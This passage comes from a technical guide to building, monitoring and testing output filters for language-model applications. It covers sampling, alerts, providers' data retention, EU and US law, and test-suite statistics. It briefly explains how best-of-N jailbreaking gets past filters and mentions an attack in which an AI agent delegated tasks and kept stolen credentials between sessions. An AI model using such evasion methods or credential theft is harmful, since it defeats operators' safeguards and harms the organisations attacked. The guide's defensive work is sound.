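Sampling near the threshold therefore works well for finding examples but poorly for ruling out misses that the detector scored as clearly harmless. If reviewers find nothing among the 2,000 responses they read from the bottom band, it could still contain as many as 15,000 prohibited responses, which is a weaker guarantee than the simple random sample gave. A second detector built differently can help, because reviewers can concentrate on responses that it scores high and the first scores low. User reports can also turn up such misses, but weighting the reports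 properly requires knowing how likely users are to report a miss.

This kind of sampling requires scores for allowed responses as well as blocked ones. A security checklist on myctrl.tools recommends logging every security control "whether it succeeds or fails", which for a storage check means keeping a short record of each response that passes. If each record contains a request identifier, a detector version and a score, and takes up 100 bytes, ten million records would take up about a gigabyte. The record does not need to include the response text, which is already in the store.

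Sampling intrudes on users' privacy, since nearly all of the 10,000 responses will be harmless parts of private conversations. Reviewers should open them under the same controls as quarantined text, and only if the operator has told users that their conversations may be reviewed.

### Useful alerts

Suppose an application handles a million responses a day and normally blocks 500. After a filter update, it blocks 900. If blocks were independent, a daily count of 500 would typically vary by only about 22, so the operator should investigate. The block records can narrow down the cause. If the extra 400 blocks come from hundreds of users and fall mostly in one category, the update probably caused the increase, and reviewers can read 50 of the blocked responses that day before deciding whether to undo it. If the extra blocks come from three accounts, somebody may be misusing the model, or an agent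 may be stuck in a loop.

A sudden absence of blocks should also trigger an alert. At 500 blocks a day, the log should gain about 21 records an hour, so a busy hour with none almost certainly means that the detector or the log has stopped working. Alerts are also useful for a rise in timeouts, a reviewer opening far more items than usual, and a quarantine identifier that matches no quarantined item.

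Too many alerts cause people to ignore them, which OWASP calls "alarm fog". If a category averages two blocks a week and the operator sets an alert for six, chance alone will trigger it in about 1.7% of weeks. With 40 such categories, the operator would get roughly two false alarms every three weeks, so rare categories need longer counting periods. Planned security tests can also set off alerts. OWASP advises operators to label test traffic in the log rather than leave it out.

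Automatic penalties are riskier than alerts. If 98% of blocks are wrong, a rule that suspends any account after three blocks would mostly punish people such as virologists and security researchers. OWASP also warns that attackers may exploit such rules to lock out other users. In an application with shared memory, for example, someone could save a note that triggers blocks in a colleague's conversations.

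### Using reviewers' decisions as labels

Each time a reviewer decides whether a block was right, the operator gains a labelled example. Microsoft has its reviewers confirm or correct the classifier's decision according to written guidelines. The application should save the reviewer's decision as a new entry linked to the block record, leaving the original unchanged, so that an investigator can later compare the two. That entry should include the policy version the reviewer applied, because a correct label under one policy can be wrong under the next.

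These labels can measure precision if reviewers choose some of the blocks at random. If they read 200 random blocks and find four prohibited responses, precision is about 2%, though the true figure could be from 0.5% to 5%. Blocks that users appeal are no substitute for a random sample, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the filter was wrong. Reviewers should also label each block before they see the detector's score. Otherwise they may defer to it, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

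Labels from blocked responses are a biased training set because all of those responses scored above the threshold. A detector retrained only on them would learn to make fewer wrong blocks but would have no examples of the prohibited content it had missed. The operator should add labelled samples of allowed traffic, and can keep some of the settled cases out of training to test later versions.

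## How long records are kept and who holds them

Deleting a response soon after it is checked protects the people it concerns, but detecting some misuse requires comparing many requests over days or weeks. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell models to companies that don't want their text kept, chose different ways to handle this conflict. Their rules cover ordinary prompts and responses as well as blocked ones, so applying them to a storage check requires some inference.

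### Misuse spread over many requests

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A filter that checks each question separately would probably pass both. Records of blocked content would not help either, because nothing would have been blocked.

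Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of slight rewordings of the same prompt until one gets through. If each version had a 1% chance, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. Records of blocks might be enough to catch this even without any text, since 299 blocks from one account in an afternoon would stand out. The main reason to keep text is therefore to catch attacks whose separate steps look harmless.

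In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Once text is deleted, nobody can steal, subpoena or misread it. An application that handles a million responses a day and keeps them for 30 days always has 30 million that an intruder could take. Keeping them for two years would raise that to 730 million. But a short retention period makes slow attacks harder to detect, because a 30-day store never holds more than about a third of the steps in an attack spread evenly over 90 days.

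### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. The rule mainly affected business customers with zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts and outputs after processing a request, because Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. Those business customers could still use older models without retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule now covers later versions, including Fable 5.2, and 30 days is a minimum. Anthropic keeps text longer if a safety investigation or the law requires it.

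Anthropic's staff can read this text only through the restricted, logged review process described in the previous section. Axios quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not adopt it.

When a model runs on a cloud platform, it can be unclear who holds the text. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon Bedrock shares Fable 5 prompts and responses with Anthropic, and an account set to zero retention gets an error if it calls the model. But according to Anthropic's page, retained data from Bedrock stays in AWS. The arrangement may have changed after the launch, and a bank would need to know which description is current. Retention can also differ within one conversation. If a classifier blocks a Fable 5 request and Opus 4.8 answers instead, Bedrock does not retain that answer or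 share it with Anthropic.

Zero-retention agreements already had exceptions. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for customers with these agreements, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* that it would continue to offer zero data retention to eligible API customers. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff see the text. The text stays on customer-controlled infrastructure. The company was also developing an option to store the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

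When the software detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI then decides whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can share the text in an appeal. If the customer refuses to share it, OpenAI has only the category and severity to judge whether the alert was correct.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective, describes how the storage works. The system saves an interaction only if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it. It encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's cloud storage, where they stay for 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record.

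Saving only some of the traffic leaves less for a thief to steal, but it could lose the harmless-looking steps that the system is supposed to connect. Suppose an attack takes ten requests, no classifier refers any of them, and the sampling rule selects 5% of traffic (an invented figure). The chance that the store contains at least two of the ten would be only about 9%.

OpenAI's data guide also lets the company withdraw zero retention for a model from particular customers after written notice. Under one alternative to zero retention, OpenAI keeps encrypted text on its own systems, and people review it only if the law requires them to. Under the other, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read text that classifiers flag.

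### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative on September 1, after consulting more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores prompts and responses in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated monitoring checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological weapons, and sends alerts to the customer. Many customers wanted their own staff to review alerts because regulations limit who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents.

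Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company that turns on only customer-owned storage may not have ruled out review by Anthropic's staff.

The table shows how each arrangement divides the work when the customer uses all the available privacy options.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Zero retention with Private Safety Processing |
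|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account |
| Encryption keys | Anthropic or the platform; eligible customers can add their own | Customer | Customer's key needed to decrypt |
| Alerts | Anthropic | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| People who can read the text | Approved reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |
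| Status in early December 2026 | In force since June 9, with temporary exemptions | Public beta | Phased rollout since September 22 |

Europa Press reported on November 24, in *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), that the first customers were using Anthropic's system. Pogorelec reported the public beta a day later. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry will be added later. On Bedrock and in Google's managed version, the cloud company runs the monitoring. Until they can join, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, although Anthropic can withdraw this exemption.

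OpenAI's data guide lists zero retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

### What neither company has shown

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety customers give up, if any, by keeping the text themselves. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the design of OpenAI's system is feasible but expects verification to be hard. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Gogia adds that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

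Giving the evidence to the customer works best when the customer is the victim. A bank whose employee's password has been stolen wants to see the alert and investigate. If the people misusing the model run the company, they receive the alerts about themselves and may be able to delete the records or withhold the key. OpenAI would at least learn the category and severity. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with zero retention, but it is less clear what Anthropic would do if a customer ignored an alert.

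Both systems also create a store that an operator's own storage check doesn't cover. If the check discards malware that Claude wrote, but the monitoring has already saved the exchange to the operator's cloud account, the malware will stay there for weeks. Filtering that store would remove the evidence the monitoring needs, so the operator should restrict access to it as strictly as to a quarantine. Anthropic's alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, so the operator can send the alerts to its ordinary security tools without copying the text.

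### Flagged consumer chats

Under Anthropic's separate rules for consumer plans, a chat disappears from a user's history as soon as they delete it and from the company's storage systems within 30 days. But according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if an automated system has flagged the chat as violating the usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

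Anthropic could have a score without the text that produced it for as long as five years. During that time, a reviewer could see that a classifier had flagged an account for weapons content but could not check whether the flag was correct. An operator with a similar policy should correct or delete the score as soon as a reviewer finds that a flag was wrong. Scores kept after the text is gone are most useful for counting how often flags occur, and the operator can do that without linking the scores to a user.

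OpenAI's API terms have no exact equivalent. OpenAI can keep its abuse monitoring logs beyond the usual 30 days if the law requires it or if doing so is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people from harm. Its 2025 policy for ChatGPT was to delete chats within 30 days of the user removing them, with similarly open-ended exceptions for security and legal obligations. A fixed limit of two years is long, but users know when the text should be deleted. Private Safety Processing does not cover OpenAI's consumer plans.

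### A grant application about chikungunya

A reviewer can learn a lot from the text of a request, as a case that Anthropic published in September 2026 shows. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected how easily it spreads and how well it evades the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request.

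Because Anthropic had the text, it could identify the virus and the properties under study, and see that the request concerned a funding proposal. A block record with only a category and a score would have shown none of this. Anthropic said that such research could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments but could also make the virus more dangerous. It could not tell from the text alone which the applicant intended. That would take evidence from outside the conversation, such as who the applicant was and whether a laboratory was supervising them.

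The case is weak evidence for the 30-day rule. Anthropic's systems blocked the request at the time, apparently without needing to compare it with others. None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos models, the only ones the rule covers. The September report supports keeping flagged text long enough for someone to read it, a much narrower requirement than keeping everything.

### European rules on deletion and logging

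The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, so an operator has to justify the period it chooses for each kind of record, whether 30 days or two years. The GDPR still applies when a pseudonym replaces a name if somebody can match the pseudonym to a person, so block records usually count as personal data.

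Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs it. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Preventing misuse is not a separate exception, so an operator that keeps flagged text for safety generally has to show that it still needs the text and, if the person objects, that its reasons outweigh the person's interests.

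The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets a minimum retention period for logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk. Articles 12 and 19 require these systems to be able to record events automatically, and their providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit, so an ordinary chatbot or writing assistant is normally outside these rules. The rules were originally due to apply to those uses from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest, so operators may need to check the current consolidated text.

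The six-month minimum conflicts less with the GDPR than it seems to, because the Act makes that period subject to data protection law. The Act also requires only records of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, which need not include every response in full. A bank that uses a model to assess credit could keep block records for six months and delete the blocked text after 30 days, unless it needs that text to explain a decision. If the bank moves a provider's monitoring logs into its own cloud account, those logs might count as under its control for the purposes of the Act. The bank would need to ask its lawyers about this before setting a 30-day expiry.

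### Reporting and preserving CSAM in the United States

US federal law (section 2258A of title 18) requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to the national clearing house as soon as reasonably possible once they actually know about it, but does not require them to search for it. After filing a report, a provider must preserve its contents for one year, keep them secure and limit which employees can see them. In May 2024, the REPORT Act extended this period from 90 days. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time.

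OpenAI keeps flagged images even under zero retention because a person has to look at an image before the company can decide whether to report it. A storage check that immediately deleted every flagged image could destroy evidence before anyone had seen it. Once the operator has filed a report, routine deletion after 30 days would break the law.

The duty to report is narrower for text. The US definition of child pornography covers visual depictions, so a story written by a language model would not usually trigger a report on its own. A conversation that reveals an adult trying to entice a real child could trigger one, because the REPORT Act added that offence to those that must be reported. In the UK, possessing some written material about abusing children is an offence. UK law allows a defence for people with a legitimate reason, but an operator active in both countries should get legal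 advice before it copies a US evidence store to a British server.

### The order in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had promised users it would erase deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep them indefinitely. It objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

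The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API traffic, but it did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their text. OpenAI no longer had to keep new logs after September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

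For European users, the order conflicted with the right to erasure. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so an American court order does not qualify by itself. OpenAI could argue instead that it needed the chats to defend itself against a legal claim, but it would be harder to show that millions of unrelated conversations were necessary for its defense.

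Storing text in the customer's account changes who might receive such an order. If the customer is a bank, for example, someone suing the bank could ask for its stored monitoring records, and the bank would have to stop deleting relevant ones once it could reasonably expect the lawsuit.

### Handling a record under two rules

An operator cannot resolve these conflicts with one expiry date for the whole store. Each record needs its own date and a way to suspend deletion:

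```
delete a record when:
    its expiry date has passed
    and no legal hold covers it
    and no required preservation period is still running
```

A legal hold is an instruction to keep evidence for a lawsuit or investigation. It should name the accounts, dates or categories it covers, so that one dispute does not stop all deletion. If the operator encrypts each record with its own key, the hold has to cover the keys too. Someone should review every hold regularly, since the records it covers won't expire until it is lifted.

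When a user asks an operator to erase a record that is under a hold, the operator can remove it from the chat history, search index and agent memory and keep one copy in a restricted evidence store. In Europe, the operator still needs a lawful reason to keep that copy. It should tell the user that it has refused part of the request, and why, unless the law forbids this. When the hold ends, the original expiry date applies again, and the operator should delete the record at once if that date has passed.

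## Building a test suite for prohibited content

A test suite can reveal some of a storage check's mistakes before release, while block records and reviewers' samples reveal them only after they have happened on live traffic. The suite contains responses that people have labelled "must block" or "must pass", and tests of the software that acts on each verdict.

### From a written rule to test items

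Suppose an operator's policy included this rule: "Do not store instructions that a reader could follow to fold a paper aeroplane." This rule raises many of the same problems as a rule about weapons, but its test items are safe to print. The person writing the suite turns each part of the rule into test items. "Instructions that a reader could follow" distinguishes folding steps from an article about flight, and "paper aeroplane" distinguishes them from instructions for folding a paper hat.

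| Response | Correct outcome | Fault that a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Fold the sheet in half and open it. Fold the top corners in to the middle, fold it shut and bend down a wing on each side." | Block | The detector misses a plain case |
| An apology and a refusal, followed by the same steps | Block | It accepts an opening refusal as proof of safety |
| A story in which a character explains the same steps | Block | It recognises instructions only when they look like a manual |
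| "Fold the sheet in half. Fold the top corners in to the middle, turn up the bottom edges and open it into a hat." | Pass | It reacts to words about folding |
| A paragraph on why paper aeroplanes glide | Pass | It reacts to the topic |
| "Please do not fold or throw paper aeroplanes in the library." | Pass | It confuses a warning with instructions |

The aeroplane steps in the first row and the hat steps in the fourth form a contrast pair, meaning they look alike but need opposite verdicts.

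Writing test items also exposes gaps in the rule. If the rule prohibits instructions for folding a paper crane, for example, it may not be clear whether instructions still count when they leave out the wings or include an impossible fold. The people who wrote the policy should settle such questions before anyone labels the item, so that labellers don't have to decide what the rule covers.

An operator could run this suite on a detector that takes the policy as input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The results would not show whether a classifier trained on chemistry can recognise a synthesis route. To test that, the operator would need items with real chemistry, written to the same plan.

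### HateCheck and XSTest

The method comes from software engineering, where a functional test gives a program a chosen input and compares its output with the specification. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used it to test hate speech detectors. They drew 59 candidate tests from earlier research and interviews with 21 staff members of 16 non-profit organisations, then kept 29 that needed only a single English text and had a clear right answer. Eighteen use hateful text, and 11 use harmless text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants". Several interviewees worried that filters catch replies that quote abuse to condemn it, so two of the tests cover such replies.

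Google's Perspective API classified about 77% of all cases correctly. It recognised 98.6% of explicitly hateful statements but only 3.8% of harmless negated sentences, such as ones saying that nobody in a group deserves to die. SiftNinja, another commercial filter, got 96.2% of those harmless sentences right but caught only 7.9% of the explicit hatred, so it was probably flagging very little. A suite with only hateful items would have made Perspective look excellent, while one with only negated sentences would have favoured SiftNinja. Both filters may have changed a great deal since 2020.

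*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies contrast pairs to chatbots. It contains 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, violent verbs with harmless targets, and questions about video games. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". There are fewer unsafe prompts because, in four of the types, each unsafe prompt is the contrast to two safe ones.

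Röttger and colleagues point out that XSTest's items are not strictly functional tests, because they require only that the model not refuse a safe prompt and don't specify what the answer should contain. A storage check is easier to test in this respect because it returns a definite verdict, which software can compare with the label without anyone having to interpret a reply.

### Labelling responses instead of prompts

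Each response in a test suite for a storage check needs its own label, because a model may give a harmless answer to an unsafe prompt. An operator who builds a suite by collecting answers to XSTest's prompts therefore cannot keep the original labels. Lenin and colleagues used pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, which are a better example to follow than XSTest.

Amazon's method for testing a model on chemical weapons also suits a storage check. According to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), experts wrote prompts about each chemical, along with accurate answers to the safe questions and criteria for refusing the dangerous ones. The accurate answers could serve as must-pass items, and they are good near misses because they concern the same substances as the dangerous questions. Refusal criteria also reduce the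 amount of hazardous text in the suite, since an expert can describe what a model should decline without writing it out. The suite still needs some real prohibited responses to measure the check's recall.

Published labels may not match the operator's policy. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, sorts responses into three unsafe types and five safe ones. One unsafe type covers responses that add no new harmful content but fail to recognise or refuse a harmful request. That failure is a fault in the model, but if the text contains nothing prohibited, a storage check might be right to save it, and an operator who reused the paper's label would still count the saved response as a miss.

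Some answers look dangerous but contain invented science or nothing a reader could use. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark that scores the harm in scientific responses, calls this "superficial harmfulness". It criticises earlier benchmarks for reducing harm to a refusal or violation rate, because such answers can distort the result.

Blocking a flawed recipe can still be sensible, because a knowledgeable reader might correct the mistake and an operator can rarely have a chemist check every response. The policy has to specify whether flawed recipes should be blocked, and the suite should then include working and flawed versions of the same instructions. The flawed versions can follow the example of ProtocolQA, one of the benchmarks Amazon used, in which each of the 108 questions contains a laboratory procedure with a single planted error.

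### Changing the form of an item

A detector that blocks a passage in one form may miss it in another. The suite should therefore repeat its items in the forms found in ordinary traffic, starting with the languages users write in. Literal translation can ruin a near miss that depends on an ambiguous word, because the other language may have no equivalent. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and drops two of the original tests, one on slurs with an innocent second meaning and one on reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. It also adapts the spelling tests to the Arabic and Chinese scripts.

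The same steps can also appear as a numbered list, a paragraph, a table or a comment in a program. To test length and position, the operator can put one passage at the beginning, middle and end of an otherwise harmless 3,000-word response. If the detector misses only the passages at the end, it is probably truncating long responses.

Chunk boundaries need a more systematic test. If the detector processes 200 tokens at a time, the operator can make ten copies of a response and start the passage 20 tokens later in each copy than in the last. Some copies will have the whole passage in one chunk, and others will split it between two. If the detector's results differ across these copies, its chunks need more overlap.

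The test suite grows quickly if it covers every combination of features. Ten passages in four languages, three formats, three lengths and three positions would make 1,080 items. Changing one feature at a time gives each passage one basic version and nine variants, or 100 items in total. The operator can then add a random sample of the combinations.

The must-pass items need the same variations as the prohibited ones. If all the long items in the suite were prohibited, a detector that only flagged long responses would look accurate.

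These are all ordinary differences between responses. Tests for deliberate disguises belong in a restricted set written by specialists, because a list of disguises that get past the filter would help an attacker.

### Testing the pipeline with a marker string

The suite can also automate the leak test described earlier, in which the operator blocks a harmless phrase and then searches for copies of it. Instead of a phrase, the automated test uses a marker, a random string that the detector blocks only during tests. A small program replaces the language model and returns a response containing the marker, so the test does not depend on what a model writes.

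```
blocked, allowed = two new random codes
set the test detector to block the first and pass the second
send one response containing each code through save_response
wait for the caches, the search index and the next backup

expect: "allowed" is in every store meant to hold responses
expect: "blocked" is in quarantine once, and nowhere else
expect: one block record exists, and it does not contain "blocked"
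```

Finding the allowed code confirms that the search works. Without this check, a search that found nothing might mean only that the search program could not open the files. Some logs should contain no response text, so the operator can search those for the request identifier instead.

A code of 20 random letters and digits will not appear by chance or change when the response is converted to JSON, but a simple text search can still miss it. Logs may be compressed, and the operator may have to restore a backup on an isolated machine before searching it. Streaming can split the code between two log entries, so the operator should also search for each half. A vector database may store only numbers computed from the text, in which case the operator has to look up the record by its identifier.

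The operator should also break parts of the system on purpose.

| Simulated fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The detector never answers | The application retries, then quarantines the response; the record has no score |
| The log is unavailable | The application holds the block record and does not save the response |
| The provider stops a response partway but returns a success code | No ordinary store contains the fragment |
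| The confirmation of a save is lost | The retry does not create a second copy |
| The application crashes before the verdict | No ordinary store contains the response |

Antivirus software has had a similar test for decades. The European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research helped to develop the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs treat as a virus by agreement. Users can use it instead of real malware to check that their scanner is running, and they can compress it to check that the scanner looks inside archives. The equivalent for spam filters is a 68-character line of text. SpamAssassin gives this line 1,000 points by default, which is enough to trigger any installation.

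Some antivirus programs do not recognise the EICAR file, so a failed test doesn't always mean that the scanner is switched off. A passed test shows that the scanner is working but is no evidence that it can recognise new malware. A marker string has the same limit. The main difference is that the EICAR file is public and never changes. If a live storage check blocked a fixed public string, anyone could write it into a shared memory and disrupt other users' work, so each test run should use a new code.

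### How many items are needed

Suppose an operator wants evidence that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.05% of permitted responses. If the true rate is *p* and the items are independent, the chance of no wrong blocks in *n* permitted items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n × p     ≈ -ln(0.05) ≈ 3
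p         ≈ 3 / n
```

For a bound of 0.05%, *n* is 3 / 0.0005, so the filter must process 6,000 harmless items without blocking any. Blocking none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts would lower the bound only to 1.2%, and blocking none of HateCheck's 1,165 harmless cases would lower it to about 0.26%.

Requiring a perfect result will reject many good filters. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.01% of permitted responses, five times better than the target, has only about a 55% chance of getting through 6,000 items without an error. Allowing a few errors in a larger test is fairer:

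| Wrong blocks allowed | Permitted items needed for a bound of 0.05% | Chance that a filter with a true rate of 0.01% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 75% |
| 2 | 12,600 | 87% |

The operator has to choose a row before running the test, because adding items until the result looks good enough would give a bad filter several chances to pass.

Instead of writing 6,000 permitted items by hand, the operator can run the filter on 6,000 random responses from live traffic and have reviewers read only the ones it blocks. If 0.1% of responses are prohibited, about 5,994 of the sample are permitted, which is close enough to 6,000. A filter near the target would block only a handful, so the review would take minutes, while reading all 6,000 at two minutes each would take 200 hours. The reviewers need the same permission and access controls as for any other sample of private conversations.

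Random traffic contains few near misses, so the operator still needs the handwritten pairs to find particular weaknesses. The error rate will usually be much higher on those pairs than on live traffic, so a combined rate would be inaccurate for both.

The formula also assumes the items are independent. Röttger and colleagues generated 3,495 of their original cases from 460 templates by swapping in the names of different groups, and a detector may give every version of a sentence the same verdict. If 6,000 items came from 600 templates and the filter always gave the same verdict to all ten versions, the test would be equivalent to only 600 independent items and the bound would be 0.5%.

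If a filter blocks all of 60 independent prohibited items, the operator can be 95% confident that its recall, the share of similar prohibited items it would block, is at least 95%. To show a recall of 99% with the same confidence, the filter would have to block all of 300 items. Each category of content needs its own set. For weapons instructions, experts would have to write most of the test items, so few operators will be able to show a recall of 99%.

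An operator comparing two versions of a filter should look at the items on which their verdicts differ. Cognetti and Krishnamachari give a separate confidence interval for each of their three configurations, and note that these intervals ignore that all three received the same prompts. Suppose a new version gets 12 items wrong that the old one got right, and corrects two. The two overall error rates might look almost the same, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

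### When people disagree about a label

Ten trained annotators checked the HateCheck cases, and five of them labelled each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. Röttger and colleagues removed the other 22 cases and all cases built from the same templates, 173 in total.

Agreement was that high partly because they had already left out difficult subjects such as humour, where people's values determine whether they find a joke hateful. Specialists labelling dual-use biology will probably disagree more often, and an operator who deletes every disputed item will have a suite that covers only the easy cases. It makes more sense to keep disputed items in a separate group with no correct answer. The operator can track how many each version of the filter blocks, and the policy writers can use them to find unclear rules.

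Wrong labels matter most when the target error rate is very low. If 1% of the labels in a set of 6,000 must-pass items are wrong, 60 of them are actually prohibited. A perfect filter would block all 60 and appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%, which is 20 times the target. Somebody should therefore reread every item where the filter and the label disagree before counting it as an error.

Language models can label items much faster than people, but they are least reliable on items that require the most expert knowledge. *SciHazard* reports that even powerful models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, fail to accurately assess how harmful and feasible scientific answers are. A model may also make the same mistakes as the detector, especially if both were trained on similar data, and the suite would then count those mistakes as correct.

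Simpler graders fail too. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a phrase list to recognise refusals, and it counted a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. That was one of only three refusals the list recorded for the unfiltered model on safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues graded every XSTest response by hand because refusals take many forms and differ between models. Two people labelled each response, and their labels matched for 93.8% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model.

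### Storing hazardous test items

A must-block item about weapons or malware is itself prohibited content, so the test suite becomes another store that needs protection. The operator can keep the harmless items and pipeline tests with the rest of its code, and put the hazardous items in a separate encrypted store that only a few people can open. The ordinary code needs only each hazardous item's identifier, label and keyed hash. Tests that use the hazardous items should run inside the restricted environment and output only verdicts and scores.

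Test software can easily leak the items. When a test fails, many tools print the failing input, and the build system saves that output where every developer can read it. The operator should set the tool to print the item's identifier instead. Sending hazardous items to an outside model for labelling creates another copy, which the provider may keep for 30 days or longer.

Specialists should write the test items, as they did for BioTIER. An amateur may write text that only looks dangerous, which would make the measured recall meaningless. An amateur may also search for hazardous details that the test does not need. Each item needs only enough detail to violate the policy, so if the policy forbids even a partial procedure, the writers can leave the procedure incomplete.

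### Child abuse material and authorised testing in the UK

Encryption and access controls do not make it lawful to hold child sexual abuse material for testing. In the UK, section 1B of the Protection of Children Act 1978 gives a defence to people who need to make an indecent image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but this defence was too narrow to protect developers who wanted to safety-test their models.

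Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is meant to change this. It has been in force since June 29, 2026, but it does not itself authorise anyone. It lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), Parliament must approve these regulations. A company therefore needs both the regulations and its own authorisation before it starts testing. The regulations can set conditions and fees, create offences punishable by a fine, and allow ministers to suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

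The UK government has said that testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. It also planned for a group of experts to oversee the protection of sensitive data, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

The defence can cover text as well as images. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in a letter that the change extended an earlier proposal to other kinds of material, such as advice on grooming techniques. The offences listed in the Act include possessing written guidance on abusing children.

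It is less clear whether the defence could cover tests of a storage check. The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether somebody could use it to do so. An authorised developer could probably test a model together with its output filter under that definition. An operator that wants to keep illegal texts only to measure a detector's recall might fall outside it, and should get legal advice first.

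An operator without authorisation can still put the hash of a harmless picture on a test list and confirm that the application blocks the picture, keeps it out of every ordinary store and alerts the right reviewer. It can also measure over-blocking with lawful text, such as child-protection guidance, paediatric advice and news reports of prosecutions. It has to ask the detector's supplier for recall figures produced by someone legally allowed to run the test.

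## Keeping filters and tests current

A filter can get worse without anyone changing it. The error rates an operator measures before release apply to the policy, main model and traffic at that time, and all three change.

### What goes out of date

Policies change when laws do. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) describes a partly automated way to keep a language-model test suite current with regulation. Software searches 16 government and policy sources, and language models match each new rule to an existing risk category or propose a new one. The current version has 335 categories, including 21 new ones drawn from 31 clauses in seven jurisdictions. Detectors need updating too. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) notes that fine-tuned classifiers such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard need new data and retraining whenever the policy changes. If a detector instead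 reads the policy each time it runs, the operator can edit the policy without retraining the detector but still has to write new tests.

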